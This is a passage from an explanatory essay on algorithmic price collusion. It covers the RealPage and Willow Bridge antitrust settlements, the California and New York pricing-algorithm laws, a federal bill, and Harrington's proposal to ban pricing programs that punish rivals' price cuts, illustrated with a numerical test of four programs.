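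| Stage | What the software may use | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | The owner's own data and public data | Data from another local market if the owner lacks two years of comparable records; surveys from before 30 September 2024 |
| Training a model | Competitors' confidential data that is at least 12 months old and not from a current lease | Rents themselves only in a model that predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer |

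Under these rules, RealPage could not train its models on data from a lease that began 14 months ago and still has four months to run. For simplicity, the settlement treats leases as no longer current once the data is 16 months old. It allows RealPage's existing models to distinguish between states but not between cities, and requires any new model trained on confidential data to treat the whole country alike.

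RealPage also can't require landlords to accept its recommendations or reward them for doing so. A landlord who wants the software to accept recommendations automatically has to choose the settings. RealPage can't artificially lower the number of flats a building aims to let, which would push up the recommended rent.

These restrictions may make some deviations harder to detect. If a landlord secretly offers a free month, its competitors can no longer learn of it through RealPage's recommendations in time to respond. But advertised rents remain visible, and the settlement does not stop a landlord from retaliating against a neighbour's public price cut.

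A federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). It runs for seven years, though the Department can end it after four. RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*). RealPage has argued that the federal settlement makes the states' claims moot, which the states dispute (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). Renters also sued, and in October a judge in Tennessee gave final approval to about $360 million in settlements with dozens of landlords (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*).

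The Department of Justice has also pursued landlords who used the software. Its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes a proposed settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments. The company may develop its own pricing software, but that software can't combine data from different owners, even if they are all Willow Bridge's clients. If it buys software instead, the product can't use competitors' rents to limit rent reductions. Willow Bridge also can't agree with a competing manager to use the same product.

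These rules depend on what counts as confidential. Under the proposed judgment that the Department of Justice (2026) filed, information isn't confidential just because a third party sells it by subscription, so landlords could presumably keep buying detailed data about each other's advertised rents.

### Two state laws and a federal bill

The settlements bind only the companies that signed them. California and New York passed more general laws in October 2025, and Congress has considered a bill.

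California's Assembly Bill 325 took effect in January 2026 and applies to all industries. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, even if public, to influence a price. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or if the user or distributor coerces someone else into adopting its recommended price. The law also makes it easier to bring a case, because a plaintiff no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

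The ban on coercion comes closest to a ban on punishment. If a landlord cut its rents in a neighbour's area until the neighbour adopted the rent their shared software recommended, a court might consider this coercion. It is less clear that the law would cover a price cut by a program that simply responds to a competitor's price.

New York's law covers only residential rents. It applies to software that collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes them, and recommends rents or other terms, even if the information isn't confidential. The law bans anyone from knowingly or recklessly using such software to help landlords avoid competing, and landlords who set rents based on its recommendations can also be liable.

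Senators introduced a federal bill, the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, in January 2025. It would ban pricing algorithms that use competitors' confidential data or were trained on it. In some circumstances, courts would presume that firms sharing such an algorithm had made an agreement. Enforcement agencies could require a firm to explain how its algorithm works.

| Measure | Main target | Does it stop independent programs from punishing each other? |
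|---|---|---|
| Airline decree | Actions that served as messages | No, airlines could still retaliate with fares on sale |
| RealPage settlement | A data source and features of a shared tool | No |
| California's law | Agreements and coercion that involve a shared tool | Generally not |
| New York's law | A shared tool for landlords | Generally not |
| Federal bill | A data source | Only if the programs rely on confidential data |

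Hartline and colleagues' objection that such laws would prevent useful learning seems too broad for these measures. Two sellers could still each train their own program on their own sales records, even if the programs' prices became correlated, because the sellers would share neither a tool nor confidential data. For the same reason, the measures would not cover the Q-learning programs that learned to retaliate in Calvano and colleagues' simulations.

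### Harrington's proposal to ban certain strategies

In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), Joseph Harrington proposed a way for the law to cover pricing programs that learn to collude. American law prohibits agreements to fix prices, which prosecutors usually prove with evidence that the firms communicated. Programs that learn to punish each other may never communicate in this sense, and their owners may not know what they have learned. Harrington therefore suggested prohibiting the pricing programs themselves if they have certain properties that support high prices, such as rewarding rivals for keeping prices up and punishing rivals for price cuts.

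Researchers would train many programs in simulated markets to find out which properties to ban. They would look for properties that are common in programs that end up charging high prices and rare in programs that compete, then check whether banning those properties lowers prices without making the programs worse at their legitimate work.

An investigator could test a real program by reading its code, or by giving it invented market data and recording its prices. The second method resembles an experiment in which economists forced a program to undercut its trained partner. The investigator can run the program twice with the same costs, demand and history, changing only the rival's price, and see what difference this makes. This is a big advantage over investigating a human manager, whose decisions can't be rerun under identical conditions.

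The difficulty is that a competitive program also reacts to a rival's price cut. The market from the section on algorithms without threats has no costs, a competitive price of 1.56 and a monopoly price of 2.08. An investigator tests four programs in this market by telling each first that its rival charged 2.08 in the last period, and then that its rival had cut its price to 1.67.

| Program | Price after the rival charges 2.08 | Price after the rival cuts to 1.67 |
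|---|---|---|
| Charges whatever earns the most against the rival's last price | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Charges 2.08 until a rival undercuts it, then 1.56 | 2.08 | 1.56 |
| Copies the rival's last price | 2.08 | 1.67 |
| Always charges 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 |

A ban on any reaction to a rival's price cut would prohibit the first three programs, including the first, which is just competing. The total variation distance that Sivachandran and Paleja use to detect punishment has the same problem because it ignores the size of a price change. All three programs would score the maximum of 1, and only the program that always overcharges would score 0.

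The investigator could instead look for price cuts so deep that they cost the seller money. But this test would find almost nothing suspicious in the second program's price war. Once the rival has cut its price to 1.67, a price of 1.56 earns less than 0.001 below the best possible profit. A threat to return to competition is credible because carrying it out sacrifices so little profit, which also makes the punishment look innocent.

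Matching a price cut is even harder to classify. Shops often match each other's prices, and customers benefit. But if both sellers in the example use the copying program, a seller that cuts its price from 2.08 to 1.67 gains about 0.17 in the first period and loses about 0.10 in every later period in which both charge 1.67. The cut is unprofitable overall if the discount factor is above about 0.63. A smaller cut could still be profitable, but matching removes much of the reason to compete.

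The first column of the table separates the programs better than the second. Only the competitive program responds to a high price by undercutting it. The other three charge 2.08 when 1.67 would earn more, which a regret audit would detect. Harrington's ban could use both columns and prohibit programs that give up profit while a rival's price is high but stop doing so after a price cut. This would catch the second and third programs and allow the first, but it would miss the fourth, which doesn't punish anyone.

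Such a rule requires the investigator to know which price would earn the most, which depends on demand and costs. Under Harrington's proposal, the investigator would have to find that price instead of determining whether firms agreed, and this may be no easier in a real market. Hartline and colleagues cite Harrington's more recent articles among the criticisms of bans on implicit communication, but their own regret test also depends on a plausible range of costs.

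Real programs are also harder to test than these four. An investigator could try all 225 states in the simplest Q-learning experiments, but a neural network that considers hundreds of past prices has far too many possible inputs to try. A program that keeps learning may pass the test and later learn to retaliate. The investigator would have to repeat the test and check that the firm was using the tested program.

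### What an inspector can check

Checking whether software has a particular function is much easier than finding out why a firm raised its prices. ATP could stop passing on fares with a first ticket date, so rivals would not receive any that an airline filed. RealPage has to let the government inspect its code, and an independent monitor will check its use of data for at least three years. Either can find out whether the software reads competitors' confidential rents when it recommends a rent.

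The airline decree also contained one ban that depended on motive. Airlines could not file a fare "intended solely to communicate" their plans. The Department of Justice made this ban workable by asking whether a reasonable passenger might buy the fare. If an airline offered the same ticket at two prices, no passenger would choose the higher one, so that fare could only serve to signal an increase. The Dallas–Atlanta discounts would have passed this test, because passengers would buy cheap tickets whatever American's reason for selling them.

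Banning the labels may have made retaliation harder to prove. Delta could tell from the matching footnotes and dates why American had cut its fares, and later the government could too. After the decree, if an airline retaliated with an ordinary fare, its rivals were more likely to misunderstand, but the airline also left much less evidence of its motive.
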